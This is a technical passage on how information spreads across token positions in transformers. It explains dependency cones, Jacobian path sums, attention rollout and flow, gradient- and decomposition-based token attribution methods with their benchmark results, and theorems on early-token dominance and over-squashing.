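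*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) gives a larger count, C(m + L, m), which is the count for a model with one more layer and would make 20 paths here.

The number of paths grows very fast. With 32 layers and a distance of 100, there are about 10³⁰ paths, too many to trace a model's behaviour by listing them one at a time. Only 32 of them go from source to target in a single jump. The 10³⁰ figure is an undercount because it treats each layer as one step, while a real layer has many heads, and each head can receive information through its query, key or value. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) separates the heads and their inputs and counts the individual connections, which are far fewer than the paths. On one task with short prompts, there were about 590,000 connections in GPT-2 small and 26 million in Llama 3 8B.

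Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, call the indirect paths between two tokens their "runway". They point out that a token's attention weight on an earlier token controls only the direct route. Information from the earlier token also arrives mixed into the tokens in between, and the softmax never gives any of those tokens a weight of exactly zero. They conclude that the receiving token can't isolate the indirect part. The attention weights alone can't do this, since a head has only one weight per position. But a head's value matrix can keep some directions in a vector and remove others, so a model could learn to filter what it takes from the tokens in between.

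### An activation at position j need not be about token j

After the first layer, the vector at a position contains information from earlier tokens. Elhage and colleagues believe that some dimensions of the residual stream at a position are often reserved for tokens other than the one at that position. At the last layer, the model uses the vector at position j to predict token j + 1.

*PowerAttention* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) directly tests how far information spreads. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2 7B, a 28-layer model, texts of about 16,000 tokens. Each text contained random sentences and one statement, such as "Passkey is apple", that gave one of six possible passkeys. The researchers trained simple classifiers to guess the passkey from the vectors at different layers and positions. In the early layers, the classifiers worked mainly near the passkey. In higher layers, they worked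 at more and more of the later positions, where the tokens were only filler.

Full attention would have let every later position receive the passkey in one step, so the gradual spread suggests that information also moves in stages. But a classifier can detect information that the model never uses, so the experiment doesn't show which of these copies affected the answer.

Suppose a head at layer 20 attends strongly to a comma. The comma's vector could hold a summary of the whole clause before it, so the comma itself may be unimportant. In that case, the head's attention pattern shows where the information was stored, but not which words it came from.

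### Sliding windows make the cone narrower

Many models save computation with sliding-window attention, in which a token attends only to the most recent W positions, including its own. Each layer can carry information at most W − 1 positions forward, so after L layers an activation can depend on positions up to L(W − 1) back.

With W = 3, the vector at layer 3 and position 7 can depend on positions 5 to 7 at layer 2, positions 3 to 7 at layer 1, and positions 1 to 7 at layer 0, so this time the sources form a cone. The window also removes three of the ten paths in the table above, the ones that jump three positions in a single layer. Only one path covers the maximum distance of six, and it jumps two positions in every layer.

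The farthest positions therefore have little influence unless the model learns to give them more weight. If every layer simply averaged over its window, position 1 would contribute 1/27 of the result in this example, while position 4 would contribute 7/27.

Residual connections reduce the reach further, because each layer carries over much of a position's old vector. In *LT2*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) model a layer's output as 95 percent the old vector and 5 percent an even average over the window. They estimate that influence drops to 1 percent about 1.5 windows away, however many layers there are. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* also concludes that adding layers doesn't extend the effective reach.

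Deng and colleagues' model doesn't support the claim about depth, because its effective reach grows as each extra layer gives information another chance to move. With a 5 percent chance of moving at each layer, information makes an average of 1.6 jumps in 32 layers and 6.4 in 128. Their bound includes this growth in a constant. For 32 layers and a large window, the model puts about 17 percent of the total influence beyond 1.5 windows, and the share falls below 1 percent only at about three windows. The effective reach is still far shorter than 32 windows.

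A trained model did better than this estimate. Chen and colleagues adapted Qwen2 7B to a window of about 2,000 tokens and trained it to retrieve passkeys. It worked well on texts of up to about 12,000 tokens, or six windows, but much worse at 16,000. The cone for 28 layers would allow about 57,000. A likely reason for the gap, given in *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022), is that using distant context takes several jumps of attention, which are hard for a model to learn. The model's reach in ordinary text may be shorter, since it was trained specifically to retrieve passkeys.

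The same experiments included dilated attention, which skips every other block of tokens. Stacking such layers never fills the gaps, so half of the earlier blocks stay outside the cone and, as expected, the model retrieved only about half of the passkeys. Chen and colleagues' own design lets tokens attend at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Any distance is a sum of such numbers, so L layers can cover every distance below 2^L. A model with this design retrieved passkeys across the full 32,000 tokens.

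Models with sliding windows often need two additions to the simple cone:

- **The first few tokens stay visible.** According to *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026), performance collapses if the window moves past the opening tokens, so designers keep them within reach of every position. This isn't a shortcut for the rest of the text, because the opening tokens can't contain information from anything after them.
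- **Some layers use full attention.** Gemma 3 has one such layer after every five with a window, which is 1,024 tokens in most versions. After the first five layers, an activation can depend on at most 5,115 positions back. After the sixth, it can depend on the whole text before it.

Other models compute a quick score for each earlier position and attend only to those with the highest scores. Every earlier position stays in the cone, even if the model doesn't select it, because a different token there might have scored high enough to displace a selected position.

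### What the cone leaves open

People most often ask why a model predicted a particular next word. In a full-attention model, the cone for that prediction excludes almost nothing, because the prediction comes from the last position and every token in the text is at or before that position. The cone is more informative about activations early in a text, models with narrow attention windows, and the effects of changing a single cell.

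A position inside the cone may also have no noticeable effect. The attention weights on it may be tiny, or a later step may cancel its contribution, as the MLP in the three-token example did when it reset a coordinate to 1. Two positions can each have millions of paths to the activation while only one of them affects it. Finding out which one requires the model's weights and the text.

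## How can the influence of each position be calculated?

The dependency cone lists the positions that could affect an activation, but not how much each one affects it. For a single layer, the Jacobian J_l(i, j) gives the effect of a small change at position j on the vector at position i. Multiplying these matrices along each path and adding up the results gives the effect over any number of layers.

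### A sum over paths

Take two layers and a small change to the starting vector at position 1. After the first layer, the change can show up at positions 1, 2 and 3, and from each of these it can reach position 3 in the second layer. The chain rule adds the three possibilities:

∂h(2, 3)/∂h(0, 1) = J_1(3, 1) J_0(1, 1) + J_1(3, 2) J_0(2, 1) + J_1(3, 3) J_0(3, 1)

Each term is one path. For L layers, a source j and a target i, the same rule gives

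∂h(L, i)/∂h(0, j) = Σ J_{L−1}(i, p_{L−1}) ⋯ J_1(p_2, p_1) J_0(p_1, j)

where the sum runs over all paths with j ≤ p_1 ≤ … ≤ p_{L−1} ≤ i. If the source is at layer k instead of layer 0, the product starts with J_k. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, use the norm of this sum to measure how strongly a transformer mixes its tokens. They estimated it in the language model Gemma 7B by changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", and recording how far the vectors at other positions moved.

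The terms have signs, so paths can cancel. If two paths pass on the same change with opposite signs, their total is zero. That total is correct, since a small change at the source has no effect on the target, but it doesn't show that both paths are active. In another text, one might outweigh the other. Adding up the absolute values of the terms instead can give a large score to a position with no net effect.

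Nobody has to list the paths to compute their sum. Suppose that the activation of interest is the component of h(L, i) along some direction u. The calculation starts with the row vector uᵀ at the target and goes back one layer at a time:

g_l(p) = Σ_{q ≥ p} g_{l+1}(q) J_l(q, p)

Here g_l(p) is the derivative of the activation with respect to h(l, p). All paths through a cell share one running total, so 32 layers and a distance of 100 positions require about 165,000 products rather than a sum over 10³⁰ separate paths. This is backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train the network. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out that a single backward pass gives the influence of every input position on one chosen direction of the output. The full Jacobian would take one pass for each coordinate of the output vector.

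There are several ways to turn the list of numbers for each position, g_0(j), into a single score. The length of g_0(j) is the largest effect, per unit of change, that a small change to token j's vector could have. The dot product of g_0(j) with the token's vector, known as gradient × input, estimates the effect of shrinking that vector towards zero. If g_0(j) is (0, 5) and the token's vector is (2, 0), the length is 5 and the dot product is 0.

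When the target is a whole vector, the choice of norm can reverse the ranking of two positions. Suppose one position's 16 × 16 Jacobian triples one direction and erases the rest, while another's passes everything on unchanged. The first scores 3 and the second 1 if we measure the most that each can stretch a vector. The first still scores 3 but the second scores 4 if we use the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

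### What a position reads and where it looks

The part of J_l(i, j) that comes from attention has two routes in it. A head gives position i the output a_i = Σ_m w(i, m) v_m, where v_m = V h_m, and V here combines the value matrix with the head's output matrix. Leaving out normalisation, the derivative for an earlier position j is

∂a_i/∂h_j = w(i, j) [ V + (v_j − a_i) q_iᵀ K / √d_k ]

This is the formula from the three-token example with general matrices. The first term, the value route, is the change in what position i reads from token j. The second term, the key route, is the change in how much weight token j gets. Since the weights add up to one, giving token j more weight takes weight from the other tokens and moves the output from the current average a_i towards v_j.

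A position's own vector also determines its query, so changing that vector changes all of the position's attention weights. When j = i, a longer expression therefore replaces the bracket, with an additional sum of w(i, m)(v_m − a_i) k_mᵀ Q / √d_k over all m.

In the three-token example, the Jacobian from token 1 to token 3 after attention has the rows (0.73, 0.31) and (−0.24, 0.18). Of the 0.73, 0.42 comes through the value route and 0.31 through the key route. The −0.24 comes entirely through the key route. An analysis that follows only the values would miss the key route's contributions.

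### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed a much simpler calculation that needs only the attention weights, averaged over the heads. In terms of the path formula, it freezes attention, which removes the key and query routes. It also replaces V with the identity and leaves out the MLPs and normalisation. A layer with weight matrix W then turns the token vectors h into h + Wh. The rows of I + W add up to two, so Abnar and Zuidema halve them:

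A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Each row of A is now a list of shares. Attention rollout multiplies the A matrices of all the layers. The product is still a sum over paths, but with numbers in place of Jacobians.

For example, if three tokens each attend evenly to themselves and every token before them, token 1 attends only to itself. Token 2 has weights of 1/2 and 1/2, which become 1/4 and 1/4 after halving, and the residual connection adds 1/2 to its own share, making it 3/4. Token 3 has weights of 1/3 each, which become 1/6 after halving, and the residual connection raises its own share to 2/3.

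| | From token 1 | From token 2 | From token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

If both layers use this matrix, six paths end at token 3 after layer 2:

| Source | Position after layer 1 | Share in layer 1 | Share in layer 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 0.167 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0.111 |
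| 2 | 2 | 3/4 | 1/6 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0.111 |
| 3 | 3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.444 |

Adding the products for each source, token 3 draws 0.32 from token 1, 0.24 from token 2 and 0.44 from itself.

After one layer, tokens 1 and 2 had equal shares of token 3's vector. After the second layer, token 1 has the larger share because token 2's vector already contained some of token 1, while the causal mask keeps token 2 out of token 1's vector. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours the first tokens for this reason in models with a causal mask, and they recommend correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to.

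Their own test used a six-layer transformer without a causal mask, trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. Over 2,000 sentences, rollout through all six layers had an average rank correlation of 0.71 with these changes, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention weights. But the first layer's raw weights reached 0.69, so most of rollout's gain over the last layer came from tracing back to the actual words. On a larger model trained to classify sentiment, none of their methods had a correlation above 0.14 with the input gradients.

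Barbero and colleagues prove a bound that links rollout to the Jacobian. The norm of the Jacobian over L layers is at most C^L times a sum over paths, where C is the largest Lipschitz constant of any layer. Each path contributes a product of attention weights, where each weight is summed over heads and includes a term for the residual connection. If C = 2, the factor C^L is about four billion for 32 layers, so the bound gives little information about the actual size of an effect. The derivation also doesn't differentiate the softmax, so it leaves out the key and query routes, as rollout does.

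### Attention flow and hidden token attribution

Rollout treats an attention weight as the exact proportion of information that moves along a connection. Abnar and Zuidema thought this too strict and proposed a second method, attention flow, in which the weight is only an upper limit, like the capacity of a pipe. A token's score is the maximum flow between it and the target. A path can carry only as much as its lowest-weight connection allows, and paths that share a connection share its capacity.

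In the three-token example, each of the three paths from token 1 can carry 1/6, which gives a flow of 0.50. The flows from tokens 2 and 3 are 0.33 and 0.67. The three flows add up to more than one because the method computes each separately. On the verb task, flow had a correlation of 0.70 with the word-replacement scores, about the same as rollout. Its correlation with the input gradients was 0.61, slightly higher than rollout's 0.54. Flow requires a lot of computation, and doubling the length of the text multiplies the amount by 16.

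Both methods count attention to a token in full, even if the token's value is close to zero and so adds almost nothing to the output. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) had already identified a deeper problem, which is that different attention weights can give the same output. For example, if three tokens have the values 0, 1 and 2, the weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) both give 1. The paper proves that infinitely many sets of weights give the same output when a text has more tokens than about the number of coordinates in a head's value vectors, which is 64 in BERT, the language model studied.

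They used gradients instead. Their method, hidden token attribution, takes the Jacobian from each input token to a vector inside the network and turns the norms into shares:

c(i, j) = |∂h(l, i)/∂h(0, j)| / Σ_k |∂h(l, i)/∂h(0, k)|

This method accounts for the value matrices, the MLPs, normalisation and changes in the attention weights, all of which rollout leaves out. Brunner and colleagues applied it to 21,723 tokens in BERT, which has 12 layers and no causal mask. A token's median contribution to the vector at its own position was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after the sixth and 10.7 percent after the last.

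By this measure, nearly nine tenths of a typical final vector's sensitivity is to other tokens. The position's own token accounts for the remaining share of more than a tenth, compared with 1.7 percent if all tokens contributed equally, since the texts averaged 58 tokens. After the last layer, a position's own token was still the largest contributor in 70 percent of cases. A vector's sensitivity to a token is also different from how much information it contains about that token. With a trained linear map, Brunner and colleagues could identify 93 percent of the input tokens from the final vectors.

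The method normalises the scores, so they don't show whether a vector is sensitive to its inputs at all. Two tokens with norms of 0.001 and 0.003 get the same shares as two with norms of 1 and 3. The norm also removes the sign, so a token that strengthens a feature looks the same as one that suppresses it.

### Measuring what each token adds

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept rollout's way of combining layers but replaced the attention weights with a better measure. Once the attention weights and the scale factor in the normalisation are fixed, the output of an attention step is a plain sum:

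y_i = Σ_j T_i(x_j) + constant

T_i(x_j) is the vector that token j adds to position i, after multiplication by the value and output matrices. When j = i, this vector includes the residual connection, so the method uses the residual's actual strength rather than assuming it contributes half.

Earlier work by Kobayashi and colleagues had scored each token by the length of this vector. Length ignores direction. Suppose three tokens add (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), for a total of (3, 0). All three vectors are equally long, but the last two cancel. ALTI, the method of Ferrando and colleagues, scores each vector by how close it is to the total:

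c(i, j) ∝ max(0, |y_i|₁ − |y_i − T_i(x_j)|₁)

where |·|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. In the example, the first token gets everything and the other two get nothing. That describes the sum well, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if somebody removed the second token. The total would then become (3, −3).

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by deleting words. A method scores high on comprehensiveness if deleting its top-ranked words greatly lowers the probability of the model's answer. It does well on sufficiency if the probability barely falls when only those words remain. For BERT on film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.31 for ALTI, 0.21 for the best gradient method and 0.09 for rollout. On sufficiency, ALTI came first or tied for first in every comparison.

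The choice of norm mattered here too, since using ordinary length instead of |·|₁ lowered comprehensiveness from 0.27 to 0.20 for another model, RoBERTa. A few coordinates in these models have very large values, which dominate the ordinary length because it squares them. ALTI leaves out the MLPs and the final classifier, so it gives the same scores whichever answer one wants to explain.

A year later, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, adapted the method to models that write text. At each layer, they calculate how much each position's vector adds to the score of a possible next word. They then use ALTI's shares to trace these amounts back to the input. In their example, two vectors add 10 and 4 to the score of "time". The word "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it adds 10 × 1/2 +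 4 × 1/4 = 6 to the score.

Unlike ALTI's own scores, these scores can be negative and depend on which word is being explained. But even if "upon" makes up half of a vector, it may not cause half of the vector's effect, because the model might use only a direction that came from the other half.

One test of the method used sentences where grammar determines which earlier word matters. In "A report about the Impressionists has", for example, the singular "report" requires "has" rather than "have". On GPT-2 and similar models, the method ranked the grammatically relevant word higher than gradients or word deletion did. This is weaker evidence than a deletion test, because the model may produce the right verb for another reason.

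### Splitting an attention output by source position

For a single attention layer there is no need for shares or small changes. With the weights that the model actually used, the component of the head's output along any direction u is exactly

u · a_i = Σ_j w(i, j) u · v_j

so each source position has its own signed contribution. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, use this to trace features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. These directions are the features, and many of them have a recognisable meaning. A feature's strength is a dot product with the attention output, plus a constant and with negative values cut off at zero, so the split applies to the dot product. Kissane and colleagues call it direct feature attribution.

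One of their examples is GPT-2 small reading "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". The model's tokeniser splits the last word into "isn" and "'t". They picked the most active feature at the final position in the attention output of layer 10, and split it by source:

| Start marker | So | Dave | is | a | really | good | friend | isn | 't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.27 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.52 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.31 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

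The largest contribution, 0.52, comes from the position of "is". By layer 10, though, the vector at that position can contain information from earlier words, so Kissane and colleagues split one of its features in the same way. Part of that feature came from the attention output of layer 2, which contained a feature active on words following "Dave". They conclude that information about Dave reaches the last position through the position of "is".

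That route is plausible, but the traced feature accounts for only 0.06 of the 0.52 total. The largest share, 0.13, is the autoencoder's error, the part of the vector that its features don't reproduce. The recursion also can't pass through MLPs, and the largest contribution to the traced feature came from the MLP in layer 5.

Freezing the attention weights can hide large effects even in one layer. Suppose a position gives weight 0.9 to a token with value 0, and weight 0.1 to a token with value 1. The output is 0.1, and the split credits all of it to the second token. But removing the first token gives the second all the weight and raises the output to 1, so the first token's presence lowers the output by 0.9. The key route in the Jacobian registers this effect, since v_j − a_i is −0.1 for the first token.

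Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, extended the exact split to whole networks. Besides the attention weights, Golden freezes the scale factors in normalisation and the nonlinear part of each MLP unit at their values for one text. The final vector is then a sum with one matrix for each input token:

y = Σ_j J⁺_j x_j

In tests on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, this "detached Jacobian" reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million, while the ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce it.

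The function f(x) = x² shows how the frozen and ordinary Jacobians differ. At x = 3, freezing one of the two factors turns the function into 3x, which gives the correct value, 9. Multiplying the ordinary derivative, 6, by x gives 18, which is wrong. If x rises to 3.1, the true value becomes 9.61, and the ordinary derivative predicts 9.6 while the frozen function predicts 9.3. The frozen Jacobian accounts for the output the model produced, while the ordinary Jacobian predicts the effect of a small change.

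An exact split is also not unique. If the network multiplies *a* from one token by *b* from another, freezing *a* credits the whole product to the second token, and freezing *b* credits it to the first. Both splits sum exactly to the product. Attention multiplies a weight, which depends on queries and keys, by a value, so freezing the weights is a choice to credit the product to the value rather than to the queries and keys.

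### Large effects that a derivative misses

The path formula has no such ambiguity, but it holds only for small changes. Suppose a position attends to two tokens with attention scores of 10 and 0. The first token gets a weight w of 0.99995. The derivative of this weight with respect to its score is w(1 − w), or about 0.000045, so the linear estimate is that lowering the score from 10 to 0 reduces the weight by less than 0.0005. The weight actually falls to 0.5. The estimate fails because the softmax is saturated, meaning that the derivative shrinks toward 0 as a head's weight on one token approaches 1.

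Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the derivative along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one and multiplies the average by the distance. Along the line from a score of 0 to a score of 10, the average derivative is 0.05, and multiplying it by the distance of 10 gives the full change of 0.5. The method also helps when a text states the same fact twice. If either mention is enough for the answer, slightly changing or deleting one of them has no effect. With a baseline that contains neither mention, integrated gradients gives each half the credit.

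The method needs a baseline that represents the absence of a token, and most language models have none. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that models that generate text from left to right never learn to treat a zero vector or a padding token as missing information. The paper's own model learns by filling in masked tokens, so its mask vector is a natural baseline. For other models, the scores depend partly on how the network responds to inputs unlike its training data.

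*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds second derivatives, which capture curvature and interactions between tokens. It combines them with a score based on attention paths and an estimate of the information lost without each token. Second derivatives help when the function curves moderately, but they don't solve saturation, because a flat region has almost no curvature either. In the example with scores of 10 and 0, including the second derivative raises the predicted fall from 0.0005 to only 0.003.

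### How the methods score on current models

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) compares many of these methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Its own method, LTP, starts with the direction that raises the score of the correct next word and carries it back through the network in one pass. LTP follows both routes through attention, but weights values by a half and queries and keys by a quarter each to keep the result from growing out of control over many layers. The true Jacobian counts every route in full.

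Each ranking was tested by replacing the vectors of the top-ranked tokens with zeros and measuring the probability of the correct next word, then repeating this with all the other tokens instead. If the ranking is good, the probability should fall in the first test and stay high in the second. The table shows the second result minus the first, summarised over different numbers of top-ranked tokens, so higher is better.

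| Method | Completing facts | Answering questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Last layer's attention weights | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention weights averaged over layers | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

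The plain gradient does about as well as chance. It comes from the exact Jacobian, but the Jacobian only describes the effect of small changes, and replacing a vector with zeros is a large one. Integrated gradients, which is designed for large changes, does much better on two of the three tasks.

Rollout does worse than a random ranking on facts and worse than the raw attention weights on every task. A likely reason is that rollout is biased towards early tokens in models with a causal mask, such as Llama. Despite the objections to attention weights, averaging them comes close to the best method when the answer is in a passage. In film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words, only LTP does much better than chance.

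Jantsch and colleagues report the same ordering on five other models. They chose how to weight the routes by comparing options on the fact-completion data, so LTP's score on that task may be slightly too high. Like the gradient, LTP is a first-order approximation, and they expect it to be less accurate where components interact strongly.

Other tests give less clear rankings. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), results depend on whether the tester masks tokens or replaces them, so only scores from identical tests are comparable. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports a flaw in a common test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. Methods that give higher scores keep more words, which makes them look better. On film reviews, random scores kept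 about 80 words on average, compared with about 18 for integrated gradients, and did better on sufficiency.

Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling the scores so that every method kept the same expected number of words. No method was clearly best on sufficiency. Over five datasets, the eight methods averaged between 0.46 and 0.51 in one of their two models, compared with 0.43 for random scores, and between 0.42 and 0.47 in the other, compared with 0.37. The methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words, so they were of little use for finding a few words that are sufficient on their own. Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average on the corresponding test of comprehensiveness, but in one model it scored only 0.520, compared with 0.499 for random scores.

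The test has two versions, which match the two routes through attention. With fixed routing, the attention weights stay as they were for the original text, so removing a word changes only the values that later positions receive. With dynamic routing, the model recomputes the weights, so the attention that later positions give to other words can also change. Removing the token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0 has no effect with fixed routing, but it can have a large effect with dynamic routing.

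## Which positions does the theory expect to dominate, and why?

The scores in the previous section describe one model on one text. Some theorems predict more generally, from the architecture alone, which positions have the most influence. Most of them predict that positions near the start of the text do, because the causal mask lets every later token attend to an early one. Position codes and training can shift influence back towards the end.

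### The first token moves by itself

In the unmasked sphere model, all tokens pull on one another. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024), in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, added the mask, so that token k moves by the rule

dx_k/dt = P_k( Σ_{j ≤ k} w(k, j) V x_j )

Here V is the value matrix, and the attention weights w(k, j) add up to one over the positions up to k. Because the sum stops at k, each token's movement depends only on itself and earlier tokens. Token 1 therefore moves independently of the others, and one can study the tokens one at a time, starting from the first.

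If V is the identity, token 1 doesn't move at all, because it receives only its own vector and the projection removes that. For two tokens whose angle has cosine u, the equation becomes

du/dt = (1 − u²) e^(βu) / (e^β + e^(βu))

This is exactly half the unmasked rate, because only token 2 moves. At β = 9, two tokens that start at a right angle take about 930 units of time to come within 8 degrees of each other, compared with 466 without the mask. They meet at token 1's starting point rather than halfway.

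Karagodin and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any number of tokens. If V is the identity, then from almost every start, all tokens converge to the starting point of token 1, for any query and key matrices and any β. Without the mask, the comparable results need identity matrices or a favourable start. The masked system has no single energy that always rises, so the proof takes the tokens in order instead. Once tokens 1 to k − 1 have gathered near one point, they all pull token k towards it, and only a token exactly opposite that point could stay away.

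Most language models put a start marker at position 1. Nothing later in the text can affect it, so its vector at each layer is the same for every text. If a network reached the theorem's final state, every position would hold the start marker's vector, regardless of the text.

### What happens with other value matrices

With a different value matrix, token 1 moves towards the eigenvectors of V that have the largest eigenvalue. Karagodin and colleagues predict the final state of the other tokens from that eigenvalue, which they assume is real:

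| Largest eigenvalue | Independent eigenvectors | Predicted final state |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | All directions | One point, where token 1 started |
| Positive | Two or more | One point in their span, set by token 1 |
| Positive | One, called ξ | Two clusters, at ξ and −ξ |
| Negative | Two or more | A cloud around their span |
| Negative | One, called ξ | Two clouds, around ξ and −ξ |

Only the result in the first row has been proved. The rest comes from simulations and partial arguments, and the second and third rows are formal conjectures under some further conditions on V. Token 1 matters much less in the third row than in the first two, because there V alone determines where the two clusters are, and the only information left about any token is which cluster it joined.

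Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) partly settled the case in the third row in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*. Their theorem assumes that all earlier tokens have already converged to ξ or −ξ. It also requires V to be symmetric with fixed eigenvectors, although its eigenvalues may change from layer to layer, and it requires the query and key matrices to keep the direction ξ separate from the others. Under these conditions, apart from exceptional paths, the next token comes arbitrarily close to ξ or −ξ at later and later times.

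This is weaker than convergence, because a token could keep leaving and coming back. It also leaves a gap in the argument from one token to the next, because the theorem assumes that the earlier tokens have converged but shows only that the new one keeps returning. The paper describes the result as a proof of the conjecture for identical layers under its assumptions, which goes further than the formal statement.

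Nguyen and colleagues also show that the conjecture needs its assumption of positive eigenvalues. One example has two tokens in the plane, β = 2, identity query and key matrices, and a value matrix with eigenvalues −1 and −1.8. Token 1 sits at ξ. If token 2 starts within 71 degrees of token 1, then under their equation it comes to rest about 43 degrees away, at neither ξ nor −ξ. Negative eigenvalues do occur in practice. Karagodin and colleagues found heads in the trained model ALBERT whose largest eigenvalue is negative.

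### Early tokens become cluster centres

Tokens can take far longer to reach their final state than any real network runs, so the clusters that form along the way matter more. Karagodin and colleagues simulated 200 tokens on a circle with β = 64 and identity matrices. By time 150 the tokens had formed seven clusters, which then barely moved until at least time 500.

Token order helps predict where these clusters form. A token is a Rényi centre if it starts farther than some distance δ from every earlier Rényi centre. A strong Rényi centre starts farther than δ from every earlier token, not just every earlier centre. The name comes from a problem about cars that park at random along a street, where each new car needs enough room.

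For example, let δ be 29 degrees and place four tokens at 0, 20, 40 and 100 degrees. Tokens 1 and 4 are strong centres, and token 2 is not a centre. Token 3 is a centre because it is 40 degrees from token 1, but it is not a strong one because token 2 is only 20 degrees away.

A strong centre hardly moves at first, because only earlier tokens can pull on it and none of them is near. When β is large, the pull fades quickly beyond a distance of about 1/√β radians. For β = 64, the proof shows that a token at position 5 moves less than 0.05 radians by time 50 if it started more than 0.6 radians from every earlier token. At position 20, where more tokens pull, the same bound is guaranteed only until about time 12.

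Early tokens are also much more likely to be strong centres. If the starting points are random and uniform, token j is a strong centre with probability (1 − δ/π)^(j−1). For δ = 0.5 radians, the value used in the simulation, this is 50 percent for token 5 and 4 percent for token 20. Early tokens therefore have an advantage long before all the tokens merge.

The proof that tokens cluster around these centres is incomplete. Karagodin and colleagues show that if well-separated centres stay fixed, every other token ends up near one of them. They do not bound how long this takes, so centres that can move might drift before the other tokens reach them.

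### Over-squashing

Where tokens end up is a different question from how sensitive the output is to each of them. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, bounded this sensitivity with a single-head version of the path bound in the previous section. If y_n is the normalised vector at the last position after the last layer, then

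|∂y_n/∂h(0, i)| ≤ C Σ_paths Π_l [ w_l(p_{l+1}, p_l)/s + δ(p_{l+1}, p_l) ]

Here w_l is the attention weight in layer l, s is a constant representing normalisation, and δ is the residual connection term, which is 1 if the path p stays at the same position and 0 otherwise. C represents the combined effects of the MLPs and the other normalisation steps.

The last token has only one path to the output, which stays at position n in every layer, while earlier tokens have many. The term "over-squashing" comes from graph neural networks, where information from many nodes has to pass through a few connections, much as the contents of a whole text have to fit into one vector here.

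More paths do not necessarily mean more influence, because each path may carry very little. In the earlier three-token rollout example, where attention is spread evenly, the first token's influence still grows with depth. Token 1 had a share of 0.32 in token 3 after two layers. If the layers continue in the same way, its share is 0.90 after ten layers and 0.9998 after 32.

A random walk can trace influence backwards through a longer text, one layer at a time. At each layer, the walk stays put with probability one half, because of the residual connection, and otherwise jumps to a random position no later than the current one. Starting from position 1,000, it reaches position 1 after about 17 layers on average and can never leave. With even attention, a few dozen layers are therefore enough for the first token to dominate a text of a thousand tokens.

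Barbero and colleagues prove a limiting version of this, in which the output depends only on the first token as the number of layers goes to infinity. The bound itself needs the first two of these assumptions, and the limit needs all of them:

- The attention weights don't depend on the token vectors, which leaves out the query and key routes.
- Each normalisation step only multiplies a vector by a constant.
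- All layers have the same attention weights, and every token after the first gives some weight to at least two positions.
- The MLPs don't stretch any difference between vectors (their Lipschitz constant is 1).
- The final normalisation divides by 4^L for L layers, which exactly cancels the growth that the bound allows. For 32 layers, that is a division by about 2 × 10^19.

The result comes from an upper bound, so it shows that the influence of every token except the first vanishes, but it shows only that the first token's influence is at most 1. Barbero and colleagues call the limit a degenerate case that many mechanisms prevent in practice. If the first token is a start marker, a model in this state would predict the same next word for every text.

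They also tested Gemini 1.5 on simple copying. When asked for the last digit of a row of ones ending in a zero, the model began to answer "one" once the row had about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first and it was asked for the first digit. A hint to check carefully also helped, as did using a row of alternating ones and zeros.

This fits the bound, but dilution could also explain it. In a long sequence, one new token is a small part of what attention averages. Barbero and colleagues prove that if two texts differ only by a repetition of the last token, their final vectors become almost identical as the texts get longer, provided position codes fade with distance. In Gemma 7B, the difference approached the limit of the computer's numerical precision after about 50 repeated digits. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart.

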